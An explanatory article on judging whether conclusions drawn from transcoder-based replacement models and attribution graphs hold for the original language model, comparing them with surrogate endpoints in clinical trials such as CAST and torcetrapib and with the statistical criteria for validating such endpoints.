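# Validating a replacement model before trusting what it says about the original network

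## Replacement models and surrogate endpoints: the background

A replacement model is a copy of a trained neural network in which researchers have swapped some components for others that are easier to read. Large networks learn their internal procedures during training, and nobody writes these procedures down. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover them, and much of their recent work uses replacement models. A researcher finds a chain of steps in the replacement and offers it as an account of the original network. The researcher then needs separate evidence that the account is true of the original.

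Medicine has faced a similar problem for decades. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as blood pressure, that a clinical trial uses in place of the outcome patients care about, such as avoiding a stroke. Some surrogates have badly misled doctors and regulators, so statisticians developed formal tests for deciding when to trust one. Those tests can also help determine when a conclusion about a replacement model holds for the original network.

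### How a transformer computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. It then assigns a score, called a logit, to every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine the probability of each token coming next.

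Every token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which each layer changes only by adding to it. Write $h^{\ell-1}$ for the stream as it enters layer $\ell$. The layer then does two things in turn:

$$x^{\ell} = h^{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}^{\ell}(h^{\ell-1}), \qquad h^{\ell} = x^{\ell} + y^{\ell}, \quad \text{where } y^{\ell} = \text{MLP}^{\ell}(x^{\ell}).$$

In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that the residual stream at any layer equals the original token vector plus everything the attention and MLP components have added so far. A researcher can therefore split the computation into separate contributions.

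Attention moves information between positions. An attention layer contains several heads, and each head computes, for every token, a set of weights over that token and the ones before it. These weights are the attention pattern. The head then adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the token's stream. Computing the pattern is nonlinear, but once the pattern is fixed, the rest of the head's computation is linear, so doubling the input from a position doubles what that position contributes.

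The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately. In its classic form it computes $y = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$, where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function applied separately to each entry of $W_1 x + b_1$. Each of these entries corresponds to one neuron. Transformers also normalize vectors at several points by dividing them by a measure of their size. The equations above omit this step.

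### Why researchers replace the MLP layers

Trying to explain an MLP layer by finding out what each neuron responds to mostly fails, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to spread each concept over many of them. Barez and colleagues still treat superposition as a hypothesis, since polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks that have more neurons than concepts to represent.

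An earlier remedy was the sparse autoencoder, which breaks up the activity at one point in the network into a small number of active features, each ideally standing for one concept. It helps show what the network represents at that point, but is much less useful for explaining how an MLP layer computes its output from its input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) explains why. A feature is typically a mixture of many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so tracing how a feature before the MLP affects one after it can mean following an unmanageable number of neurons. Gradients can measure this effect, but only for a single input. If a feature for Polish surnames drove some later feature on one prompt, the researcher would still not know whether English surnames drive it too.

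A transcoder is a learned substitute for a whole MLP layer. When transcoders replace the MLPs, the direct effect of an earlier feature on a later one at the same token is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by a number that is the same for every prompt.

The case for replacing neurons has weakened somewhat since. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 open-source transcoders and found that many of their features closely track a single MLP neuron. In late layers, these "neuron features" typically account for around half of all feature activity, and for more in some models. The paper also found that a neuron's strongest activations are about as easy to interpret as a transcoder feature's, though its weaker ones are not. Transcoders were still clearly better on very specific concepts. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder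 feature responded most strongly to the phrase itself in 75.6% of cases, while the best-matching neuron almost never did. There is still a reason to use a replacement model, but it depends more on the research question than the early papers suggested.

### Transcoders and what their training optimizes

A transcoder is a wide, sparsely active layer that researchers train to predict an MLP layer's output $y$ from its input $x$. It computes

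$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each feature has one row of the encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ and one column of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$. The row is the residual stream direction the feature responds to, $a_i$ is the strength of the response, and the column is the vector the feature contributes to the output. Each transcoder in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which studies whether language models plan a word before generating it, has 163,840 features.

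The function $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero. Dunefsky and colleagues used ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. A common alternative is JumpReLU, which sets everything below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. With a threshold of 0.5, an input of 0.3 gives 0 and an input of 0.7 gives 0.7.

Training leaves the original network untouched and adjusts the transcoder's weights to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

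$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i.$$

The first term is the squared error, and the second is a sparsity penalty. The number $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the researcher will give up for fewer active features.

A transcoder of this sort is a per-layer transcoder (PLT), because its features write only to the layer at which they read. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features read at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

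$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

The CLT thus reconstructs the fifth MLP's output from features in layers one to five. This can shorten explanations, because a CLT can use a single "Copenhagen" feature where PLTs need a new one at layer after layer. On a prompt about capital cities, the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps long with a CLT and 3.7 with PLTs. However, a CLT is larger. For a 32-layer network, Barez and colleagues count 528 decoder matrices for a CLT and 32 for PLTs.

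The CLT's loss has the same two parts, summed over $L$ layers:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{i} \tanh\!\left(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\right).$$

Here $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ is all of feature $i$'s decoder vectors concatenated, and $c$ is a constant. Tanh rises from zero and levels off at one, so each strongly active feature adds about $\lambda$ to the loss regardless of its exact strength, and the penalty is roughly proportional to the number of active features. The largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token.

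This loss falls only when the replacement reconstructs each layer's output more closely on the training text or uses fewer active features. It doesn't measure whether a person can make sense of a feature; researchers hope that sparsity will bring that about, and check afterwards. The loss also ignores the network's final prediction, so two errors of equal size raise it equally even if one changes the next token and the other changes nothing. Better reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee closer predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons of Gemma 3 4B and added a small learned correction. The resulting model's predictions were closer to the original's than those of a transcoder-based replacement, although its reconstruction of the layer outputs was much worse.

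The loss also has no term that penalises computing the output differently from the original network. Ameisen and colleagues say that a CLT with zero error on its training text might still have learned a different function, whose outputs would differ from the original's on unfamiliar inputs. In a review of the method by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues add that the training objective preserves information but not its geometry. They give addition as an example. Other work suggests that transformers represent numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry, while transcoders trained on such networks yield what look like entries in a lookup table.

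### Three models that are easy to confuse

The original network is the trained model about which somebody wants a conclusion.

The replacement model is the original network with every MLP output $y^{\ell}$ replaced by the transcoders' reconstruction $\hat{y}^{\ell}$. It computes its own attention and runs on any prompt. Researchers train the transcoders on residual streams from the original network, but in the replacement model every layer after the first receives a stream that already contains reconstruction errors from earlier layers. Those errors can compound, and the final output may differ from the original network's.

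The local replacement model exists for one prompt only. To build it, researchers run the original network on that prompt, record what happens inside, and make three changes to the replacement model:

- They freeze the attention patterns at the values recorded from the original network.
- They freeze the normalization denominators (the numbers by which the network divides its vectors) in the same way.
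- At each token and layer they add back the reconstruction gap, $e^{\ell} = y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}$, as a fixed vector.

| | Original network | Replacement model | Local replacement model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP outputs | $y$ | $\hat{y}$ | $\hat{y} + e$, which equals $y$ |
| Attention patterns | its own | its own | copies of the original's |
| Normalization denominators | its own | its own | copies of the original's |
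| Prompts | any | any | one |
| Final output | the reference | may differ | identical on that prompt |

The exact match in the last cell of the table follows from the definition $\hat{y} + e = y$, so it would hold however bad the transcoder was. If $\hat{y}$ were zero everywhere, $e$ would be the whole MLP output and every logit would still be correct. An exact match on the prompt is therefore no evidence that the features explain anything.

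*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* notes that a replacement model's error terms are specific to a single input, so the model behaves identically to the original network only on that input. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and drifts from it farther away. The two models can diverge even on the same prompt when a researcher perturbs a feature in both. Ameisen and colleagues call the extent to which the models respond alike "mechanistic faithfulness".

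### Attribution graphs and the Dallas example

Freezing has a purpose: it removes every nonlinearity except the features' own thresholds. The input that a feature receives before its threshold, its preactivation, is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier parts of the model, and researchers can draw that sum as an attribution graph. The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the candidate output tokens, and error nodes, which carry the reconstruction gap and have no explained causes. An edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

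$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the linear routes from one to the other, through the residual stream and through the frozen attention heads.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Texas" feature gets 2.0 from a "Dallas" feature, 0.7 from a "state" feature, −0.2 from various others and 0.5 from error nodes. The graph accounts for all of the feature's preactivation of 3.0, but nobody can interpret the 0.5 from error nodes.

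The full graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, which is too many to read, so researchers prune it. With their default settings, Ameisen and colleagues typically cut the number of nodes tenfold and lost about 20% of the explained behavior. They then grouped features with similar roles by hand and named the groups.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it might have memorized a similar sentence.

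In the graph for this prompt, features for Dallas raise the activity of features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" raise the activity of a group of features that promotes naming a capital. The Texas group and the capital group both feed features that promote the word "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut that skips the Texas step.

The graph supports only the claim that, in the local replacement model, on this prompt and with attention held fixed, the output "Austin" depends in part on a chain from Dallas through Texas. Lindsey and colleagues likewise attribute the two-step reasoning at this stage to the replacement model. They treat the graph as a source of hypotheses about Claude 3.5 Haiku itself, and they then tested this one by intervening on the original network.

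The claim does not cover several things. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph does not show why a head moved information from one token to another, which is sometimes the whole explanation for an answer. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traced its answer, "B", to features active at option B, but did not show how the model had picked 1945 over the other dates. A graph also covers only one run. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare it to an execution trace, since a graph can show how a model added 57 and 39 without showing how the model adds in general.

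The Dallas example is also a favorable case. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their published examples from these successes. Other researchers have since found a similar Dallas–Texas–Austin graph, including the shortcut, in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. This makes it less likely that the original result was a fluke, but it does less to rule out a distortion introduced by transcoders, because both graphs were made with them.

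### Surrogate endpoints

In a typical clinical trial, researchers randomly assign patients to a treatment or a comparison, such as a placebo, and compare the two groups' outcomes. The true endpoint is the outcome that matters to patients. In the standard wording, given in Weir and Taylor's (2022) statistical review *Informed decision‐making*, it reflects how a patient "feels, functions or survives". A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that researchers use in its place, expecting it to predict the benefit or harm to patients. The usual notation is $Z$ for the treatment a patient gets, $S$ for the surrogate and $T$ for the true endpoint.

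In a trial of a new pill for high blood pressure, the pill is the treatment. Patients take it to avoid strokes, so stroke is the true endpoint. Blood pressure after a few weeks is the surrogate. Few patients would notice a change in their blood pressure if nobody measured it, and the trial uses it only because of its connection with strokes and other diseases.

Using a surrogate can make a trial much smaller and faster. Suppose that 1% of such patients have a stroke in a given year and that the pill cuts this to 0.75%. By the standard sample-size formula, a one-year trial would need roughly 22,000 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Following patients for five years would reduce that to about 4,200 per group, but the trial would take four years longer. Now suppose that the pill lowers blood pressure by 5 points on average, and that the standard deviation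 across patients is about 15 points. A trial of that effect would need about 140 patients per group and could finish within months. The stroke trial has to be larger mostly because strokes are rare, so nearly all of its patients contribute no event, whereas every patient has a blood pressure to measure.

According to Weir and Taylor, surrogate endpoints give patients faster access to new treatments. They also let companies run smaller, quicker and cheaper trials, or study a broader population with a trial of the same size. These are sensible reasons to use them. If lowering blood pressure with a particular pill does prevent strokes, waiting five years for proof means that some patients will have strokes the pill could have prevented.

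The parallel with replacement models has limits. A blood pressure reading comes from the same patient who may later have the stroke, whereas a replacement model is a separate object built to resemble the original. Interpretability researchers also have an advantage over trialists because they can intervene on the original network directly and see the result at once. Statisticians wrote their criteria for patients and trials, so applying them to transcoders means first deciding what counts as a treatment, an effect and a trial.

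In both fields, people study one thing but make decisions that depend on another. A drug trial that measured only blood pressure supports a conclusion about blood pressure, but a doctor who prescribes the drug is relying on a conclusion about strokes. Similarly, an attribution graph supports a conclusion about a local replacement model on one prompt. A company that cited the graph as a reason to release its language model would be relying on a conclusion about the language model itself, on prompts that nobody has traced.

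## Drugs that improved the surrogate and failed the patient

Doctors had good reasons to trust the surrogates in the four cases below. In each case, a treatment improved the surrogate, but a randomized trial then found that the patients who received it fared worse than the comparison group.

### Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack

Many people who survive a heart attack have premature heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. By the late 1980s, several studies had found that patients with more of these beats were more likely to die, regardless of how strongly their hearts pumped. Sudden cardiac death often comes from a disordered rhythm in the same chambers, so it was reasonable to expect that suppressing the premature beats would prevent some deaths.

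Encainide and flecainide suppressed premature heartbeats well. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved both drugs for life-threatening rhythm disorders and for some milder ones that caused symptoms, but doctors also gave them to people whose premature beats were benign. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) cites the manufacturers' estimate that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other.

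The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began enrolling patients in June 1987 to find out whether suppressing premature heartbeats saved lives. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, its patients had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six premature beats an hour. Doctors first tried the drugs on each patient, and only those who responded were randomly assigned to drug or placebo, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the trial's registry entry. Everyone who then took encainide or flecainide had already shown the desired effect on the surrogate, so this group should have benefited if suppression protected people.

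In April 1989 the board monitoring the trial's safety found 56 deaths among 730 patients on the two drugs and 22 among 725 on placebo, and the investigators stopped giving both drugs. Journal Watch (1991) gives the final counts after an average of ten months: 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 among 743 on placebo (3.5%). The death rate on the drugs was about 2.4 times the rate on placebo, though later accounts, including Fleming and Powers (2012), in *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, often say that the drugs tripled it. Abnormal heart rhythms killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Other heart problems killed 17 and 5, and causes unrelated to the heart killed 3 and 5.

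The investigators could not say how the drugs had killed people. Their one clue was that nonfatal rhythm problems and heart attacks were about equally common in both groups. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* describes this as similar rates of events but more deaths from them on the drugs. Maloney had already pointed out that such a drug can turn harmless premature beats into a lethal rhythm, or make the heart more likely to fibrillate when part of it loses its blood supply. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* likewise attributes the deaths to scar tissue and to poor blood flow that earlier treatment had not corrected. If this is right, the drugs calmed the heart under ordinary conditions, when doctors were recording its rhythm, but made it more vulnerable in an emergency.

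Two further results weaken the case for the surrogate. Moricizine, a third drug in the program, also suppressed premature beats. In the first two weeks of a follow-up trial, 17 of 665 patients taking it died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 on placebo or no treatment. Beta blockers improved survival in patients with these rhythm problems after a heart attack, but Maloney notes that the benefit seemed unrelated to suppressing premature beats.

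### HDL cholesterol and heart disease

HDL and LDL are particles that carry cholesterol in the blood. People with low HDL cholesterol or high LDL cholesterol have more heart disease. The protein CETP moves cholesterol from HDL to LDL, so a drug that blocks CETP should raise HDL cholesterol and lower LDL cholesterol.

The case for such a drug rested on genetic and animal evidence as well as a correlation. *Unravelling HDL* describes population studies in which people with gene variants that weaken CETP had higher HDL, lower LDL and less cardiovascular disease. One of these variants also appeared in an unusually long-lived group of Ashkenazi Jews. *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors* reports that blocking CETP prevented artery disease in rabbits.

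Pfizer tested its CETP inhibitor, torcetrapib, in the ILLUMINATE trial of 15,067 patients aged 45 to 75 who had cardiovascular disease or type 2 diabetes. All of them took atorvastatin, a statin that lowers LDL. Of these, 7,533 also took torcetrapib and the other 7,534 took a placebo. The investigators planned to follow them for an average of four and a half years.

After one year, HDL cholesterol in the torcetrapib group had risen by 72%, from 49 to 83 mg/dL, and LDL cholesterol had fallen by 25%. In December 2006, the safety monitoring board found 82 deaths in the torcetrapib group and 51 in the comparison group, and Pfizer stopped the trial. Patient Care reported that a Pfizer executive had told investors earlier that week that the company was preparing to submit the drug for approval.

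The American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010) gives the results after a median of 550 days. Major cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes, occurred in 6.2% of patients on torcetrapib and 5.0% of the others. Death rates were 1.2% and 0.8%. The torcetrapib group had 49 cardiovascular deaths and 40 deaths from other causes; the other group had 35 and 20. Detecting these differences took a very large trial. With 140 patients per group, enough to detect a typical drop in blood pressure, the same death rates would have produced about two deaths in the torcetrapib group and one in the other.

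The first suspected cause was blood pressure, which had risen by 5.4 points on torcetrapib and by 0.9 without it. But the death rate was lower among patients whose blood pressure rose by more than 2.5 points (0.9%) than among the rest (1.5%). Torcetrapib also raised levels of aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt and lose potassium, and patients with a larger fall in potassium did die more often. These comparisons are only suggestive because the investigators made them after seeing the results.

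Animal work gives firmer evidence that torcetrapib did more than block CETP. According to *High-Density Lipoprotein*, the drug raised blood pressure in rats, which have no CETP to block. In *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics*, Williams, Murthy and colleagues (2018) compared stored blood samples taken from ILLUMINATE patients before treatment and three months into it. Of the 986 proteins they could measure reliably, 200 had changed in patients on torcetrapib. Many of these are involved in inflammation and immunity, and eight are connected with aldosterone. A nine-protein risk score had also worsened by three months, before the harm appeared in the patients' health.

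Side effects of this kind would explain why patients did worse on torcetrapib, but not why raising HDL did so little good. Dalcetrapib, a later CETP inhibitor, did not raise blood pressure, and it still failed to reduce cardiovascular deaths. Evacetrapib, another, improved patients' cholesterol readings, yet *Evacetrapib and Cardiovascular Outcomes in High-Risk Vascular Disease* reports that 12.9% of patients on the drug had a cardiovascular event, compared with 12.8% on placebo. These trials suggest that raising HDL brought little of the expected benefit and that torcetrapib also did harm of its own, though some accounts, such as *Beyond Body Weight*, blame its failure entirely on side effects.

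### Bone density and fractures

Many women lose bone after menopause, and women with lower bone density have more fractures. Sodium fluoride stimulates bone formation, and in the 1980s it raised bone density more than any other available drug. According to *Rethinking the Appraisal and Approval of Drugs for Fracture Prevention*, eight European regulators had approved it before a randomized trial challenged the belief that it prevented fractures.

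That trial, which Riggs and colleagues published in 1990, assigned 101 women to sodium fluoride and 101 to placebo, and gave all of them calcium. DeMets reports in *Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes* that fluoride raised bone density by 35% in the spine and 12% in the neck of the thigh bone. The women taking it had 163 new spinal fractures, compared with 136 in the placebo group, and 72 fractures elsewhere, compared with 24. These counts include several fractures in some women. Chance could explain the difference in spinal fractures, but it is a poor explanation for the threefold difference elsewhere.

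A density scan measures how much mineral a bone contains, but a bone's strength also depends on its structure. The bone that women gained on fluoride was evidently weaker than its density suggested. *Updated consumer risk assessment of fluoride in food and drinking water* reports that in several trials, patients on high doses of fluoride had more leg pain, which a European expert panel took to indicate incomplete fractures.

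### Red blood cells and survival in kidney disease

People with end-stage kidney disease often have too few red blood cells. Doctors track this with the hematocrit, the percentage of blood volume that red cells take up. Patients with a higher hematocrit live longer, and the drug Epogen raises it by stimulating the body to make more red cells.

The Normal Hematocrit Trial assigned 1,233 patients to either a standard dose of Epogen or a higher one. Fleming and Powers report that the higher dose raised patients' hematocrit, but it also raised the rate of death or heart attack by 30%, or 38 more patients. Yet within each group, patients who reached a higher hematocrit did better. With both groups pooled, each additional 10 points of hematocrit was associated with a roughly 30% lower risk of death.

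These findings are compatible. Healthier patients probably reach a higher hematocrit on any dose, which would produce the correlation inside each group. The larger dose could still harm patients in other ways, and Fleming and Powers suggest blood clots. This trial is the most instructive of the four because the investigators could check whether the surrogate still predicted survival among treated patients. In CAST, a skeptic could have objected that nobody had checked whether premature beats still predicted death in patients taking the drugs. Here, hematocrit did still predict survival among treated patients, but the treatment's effect on hematocrit was a misleading guide to its effect on survival.

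### Four ways for a surrogate to fail

In 1996 the statisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets published *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials: Are We Being Misled?*, which explains such failures with causal diagrams. In the ideal diagram, the disease affects the surrogate, the surrogate affects the true endpoint, and the treatment acts only by changing the surrogate. Reality can depart from this in four ways:

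- The surrogate is not on the causal path. A pregnant woman with HIV is more likely to infect her baby if her count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, is low. Fleming and Powers argue that boosting the count late in pregnancy would not protect the baby, because the amount of virus in the mother's blood drives both the low count and the infection.
- The disease has several causal paths, and the treatment affects only the one that runs through the surrogate. In a Swedish trial of two whooping cough vaccines, the vaccine that produced more of two leading antibodies prevented only 58% of cases. The other prevented 85%, probably because it also provoked immune responses to parts of the bacterium that the first vaccine lacked.
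- The treatment works by a path that bypasses the surrogate. Interferon cut serious infections by 70% in children with a rare immune disorder but had no detectable effect on their cells' ability to kill bacteria, which the trial's designers had considered using as the main measurement. Had they done so, they would have dismissed a useful drug.
- The treatment has effects of its own, outside the disease process. A drug may correct the surrogate and still cause blood clots.

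The last pattern best fits CAST, torcetrapib and the high dose of Epogen. If premature beats were only a sign of a damaged heart, that would explain why suppressing them didn't help, but not why the drugs killed patients. Likewise, if HDL is not on the causal path, that would explain why evacetrapib made no difference, but torcetrapib's excess deaths would still require some other effect of the drug. Fluoride combines two patterns, because density is only one of the things that determine whether a bone breaks, and fluoride seems to have made another worse.

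The ACCORD trial is harder to classify. More aggressive treatment of type 2 diabetes lowered patients' HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, by a percentage point more than standard treatment did, but more of those patients died. Fleming and Powers class this as an off-target effect and suggest dangerously low blood sugar as one cause. But low blood sugar is an excess of the intended effect, so the treatment may have done harm partly through the path that the surrogate was tracking.

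Fleming and Powers add a problem that the diagrams leave out, which is that researchers may measure a surrogate on the right path at the wrong time. Reteplase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks, restored full blood flow in 60% of patients after 90 minutes, compared with 45% for the older drug alteplase. A trial of 15,000 patients then found no survival advantage, with 30-day death rates of 7.43% for reteplase and 7.22% for alteplase. When researchers rechecked the earlier data, they saw that reteplase had been behind at 30 minutes, with 27% compared with 39% for alteplase.

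A conclusion drawn from a replacement model could fail in similar ways. A transcoder feature might track a concept without being a step in how the original network reaches its answer, much as the CD4 count tracks the virus. A researcher's change to the original network might also act through the reconstruction gap, which an attribution graph shows only as error nodes. As with premature beats, a measurement under ordinary conditions may reveal little about unusual ones.

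### Surrogates that have served well

Blood pressure has the strongest record as a surrogate. *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) describes it as well accepted, since trials had amply shown that lowering it prevents heart attacks and strokes. Makers of new blood pressure drugs therefore had to show only that the drugs lowered it. In 2005 an FDA advisory committee reviewed trials that together included 500,000 patients. Each trial had measured a drug's effect on both blood pressure and cardiovascular events, and larger drops in pressure reliably went with larger reductions in events.

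The committee's evidence covered five classes of drug separately, because each class might have had its own side effects. It also covered several true endpoints, and the results differed among them. Fleming and Powers report that a drug's effect on blood pressure predicted its effect on strokes very well, on heart attacks and deaths less well, and on heart failure poorly. The claim that blood pressure is a valid surrogate is therefore incomplete unless the endpoint is specified.

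HIV viral load, the amount of virus in the blood, is another success. *Surrogate endpoints in trials* lists it among the measurements that US and European regulators have accepted when approving drugs. One reason to trust it is that the virus causes the damage, so a treatment that removes most of the virus and keeps it down removes the cause. The CD4 count reflects the damage that follows. DeMets describes a trial in 467 patients where two HIV drugs differed clearly in their effect on the CD4 count after two months, yet 157 patients on one drug and 152 on the other developed AIDS or died. Still, Fleming and Powers rate large and lasting reductions in viral load as only "reasonably likely" to predict benefit, and only in some settings, which places viral load a level below blood pressure.

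Fleming and Powers consider HbA1c a validated surrogate for the damage diabetes does to small blood vessels, such as those in the eye. But the diabetes drug rosiglitazone lowered HbA1c and, according to later trials, increased heart disease and deaths. A drop in HbA1c is therefore better evidence that a drug protects eyesight than that it prevents heart attacks.

The successful surrogates thus lie close to the cause of the harm. Blood pressure is also backed by many randomized trials that measured both it and the true endpoint, evidence that HDL and bone density lacked when people began to rely on them. A plausible mechanism was not enough to tell good surrogates from bad, since torcetrapib was supported by genetics, animal experiments and population data.

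DeMets, Psaty and Fleming warn in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* that a surrogate validated for one class of drugs may fail for another class, or even for another drug in the same class, if the new drug has different unintended effects. Fleming and Powers give torcetrapib as an example. Trials of statins had supported using cholesterol levels as a surrogate, and developers relied on that evidence for CETP inhibitors, which work differently. The statin trials could not have revealed torcetrapib's effect on aldosterone.

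## How statisticians test a surrogate endpoint

During the 1980s, AIDS doctors needed to judge new drugs long before enough patients had died to show whether the drugs worked. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, cite this need as a major reason statisticians began to define surrogates formally. Weir and Taylor describe two strategies that resulted from this work. One combines a treatment's effect on the surrogate with the surrogate's effect on the true endpoint. The other tests whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on the true endpoint. The earliest methods follow the first strategy and need only one trial.

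### Prentice's criteria

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that $S$ is a surrogate for $T$ if a test of whether the treatment affects $S$ is also a valid test of whether it affects $T$. Write $f(T)$ for the distribution of $T$ among all patients and $f(T \mid Z)$ for its distribution within a treatment group. The definition then reads

$$f(S \mid Z) = f(S) \iff f(T \mid Z) = f(T).$$

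The treatment $Z$ appears in the definition, so $S$ is a surrogate only for a particular treatment, unless $S$ and $T$ are the same quantity on different scales. Nobody can check the definition directly in a single trial, so Prentice derived four conditions that a trial can address:

1. The treatment affects the true endpoint: $f(T \mid Z) \neq f(T)$.
2. The treatment affects the surrogate: $f(S \mid Z) \neq f(S)$.
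3. The surrogate predicts the true endpoint: $f(T \mid S) \neq f(T)$.
4. Once the surrogate is known, the treatment carries no further information about the true endpoint: $f(T \mid S, Z) = f(T \mid S)$.

The fourth does most of the work. For blood pressure, it requires that two patients with the same reading have the same risk of stroke whether or not they take the pill. To see why it matters, split the distribution of $T$ by the value of $S$:

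$$f(T \mid Z) = \int f(T \mid S, Z)\, f(S \mid Z)\, dS.$$

If the treatment does not affect $S$, then $f(S \mid Z)$ is $f(S)$. If the fourth condition also holds, then $f(T \mid S, Z)$ is $f(T \mid S)$, and the integral reduces to $f(T)$. The treatment therefore has no effect on the true endpoint either.

The reverse holds when $S$ has two possible values but can fail when it has more. Buyse and Molenberghs give an invented trial with 500 patients per group and a surrogate with three levels. In both groups, 20%, 50% and 80% of patients at those levels have the event that $T$ records, so the fourth condition holds exactly. The treatment moves 200 patients out of the middle level, 100 to the lowest and 100 to the highest. It clearly affects $S$, but 56% of patients in each group have the event.

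A bigger difficulty is that the fourth condition requires there to be no effect, and a statistical test can fail to detect an effect but cannot show that none exists. Buyse and Molenberghs analyze a trial of interferon in 190 patients with age-related macular degeneration, a disease that gradually destroys sight. The surrogate endpoint was losing at least two lines on an eye chart by six months, and the true endpoint was losing at least three lines by one year. Interferon turned out to be harmful. On the drug, 54% of patients reached the surrogate endpoint, compared with 37% on placebo, and 54% reached the true endpoint, compared with 38% on placebo. The data met the first three conditions at the usual 5% significance level.

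Statisticians check the fourth criterion by comparing patients with the same surrogate result. Among those who had not lost two lines by six months, 9 of 40 on interferon and 9 of 65 on placebo lost three lines by one year. Among those who had, the counts were 38 of 47 and 30 of 38. Neither difference is statistically significant, so the surrogate passes. But by the standard formula, the 95% confidence interval for the first difference runs from 7 percentage points in interferon's favor to 24 points against it, while the drug's whole effect was 16 points. The data are compatible with a surrogate that captures all of the drug's effect and with one that misses much of it. A smaller trial would have been even more likely to pass, because it would have had less power to detect a difference.

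Researchers sometimes treat such a result as proof. *Potential surrogate endpoints for overall survival in locoregionally advanced nasopharyngeal carcinoma*, an analysis of a head and neck cancer trial, found no significant remaining effect of treatment on five-year survival (all p-values were above 0.10) and concluded that its surrogates met the fourth condition.

More data would not fix the other problem, which is that $S$ and $T$ usually have common causes. Suppose that half of all patients are robust and half are frail. Robust patients have a good surrogate reading with or without the drug, and 10% of them die. Frail patients have a good reading only on the drug, and their death rate is 40% with a bad reading and 30% with a good one. The drug cuts the overall death rate from 25% to 20%, entirely by improving the surrogate reading.

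Among patients with good readings, those not taking the drug are all robust, and 10% die. Those taking it are a mixture of robust and frail, and 20% die. The fourth condition therefore fails, and the drug appears to harm these patients.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose the drug also lowers every patient's risk by 10 points through a route unrelated to the surrogate. Patients with good readings now die at a rate of 10% in both groups, so the fourth condition holds wherever the groups can be compared, even though two thirds of the drug's benefit bypasses the surrogate. Randomization doesn't prevent this, because it balances robust and frail patients between the two groups as a whole, but not among patients with good readings, since the drug affects who gets one.

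### The proportion of the effect explained

Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992) replaced the pass-or-fail test with an estimate. Let $\beta$ be the treatment's effect on $T$, and let $\beta_S$ be the effect that remains after adjusting for $S$. The proportion explained is

$$PE = \frac{\beta - \beta_S}{\beta}.$$

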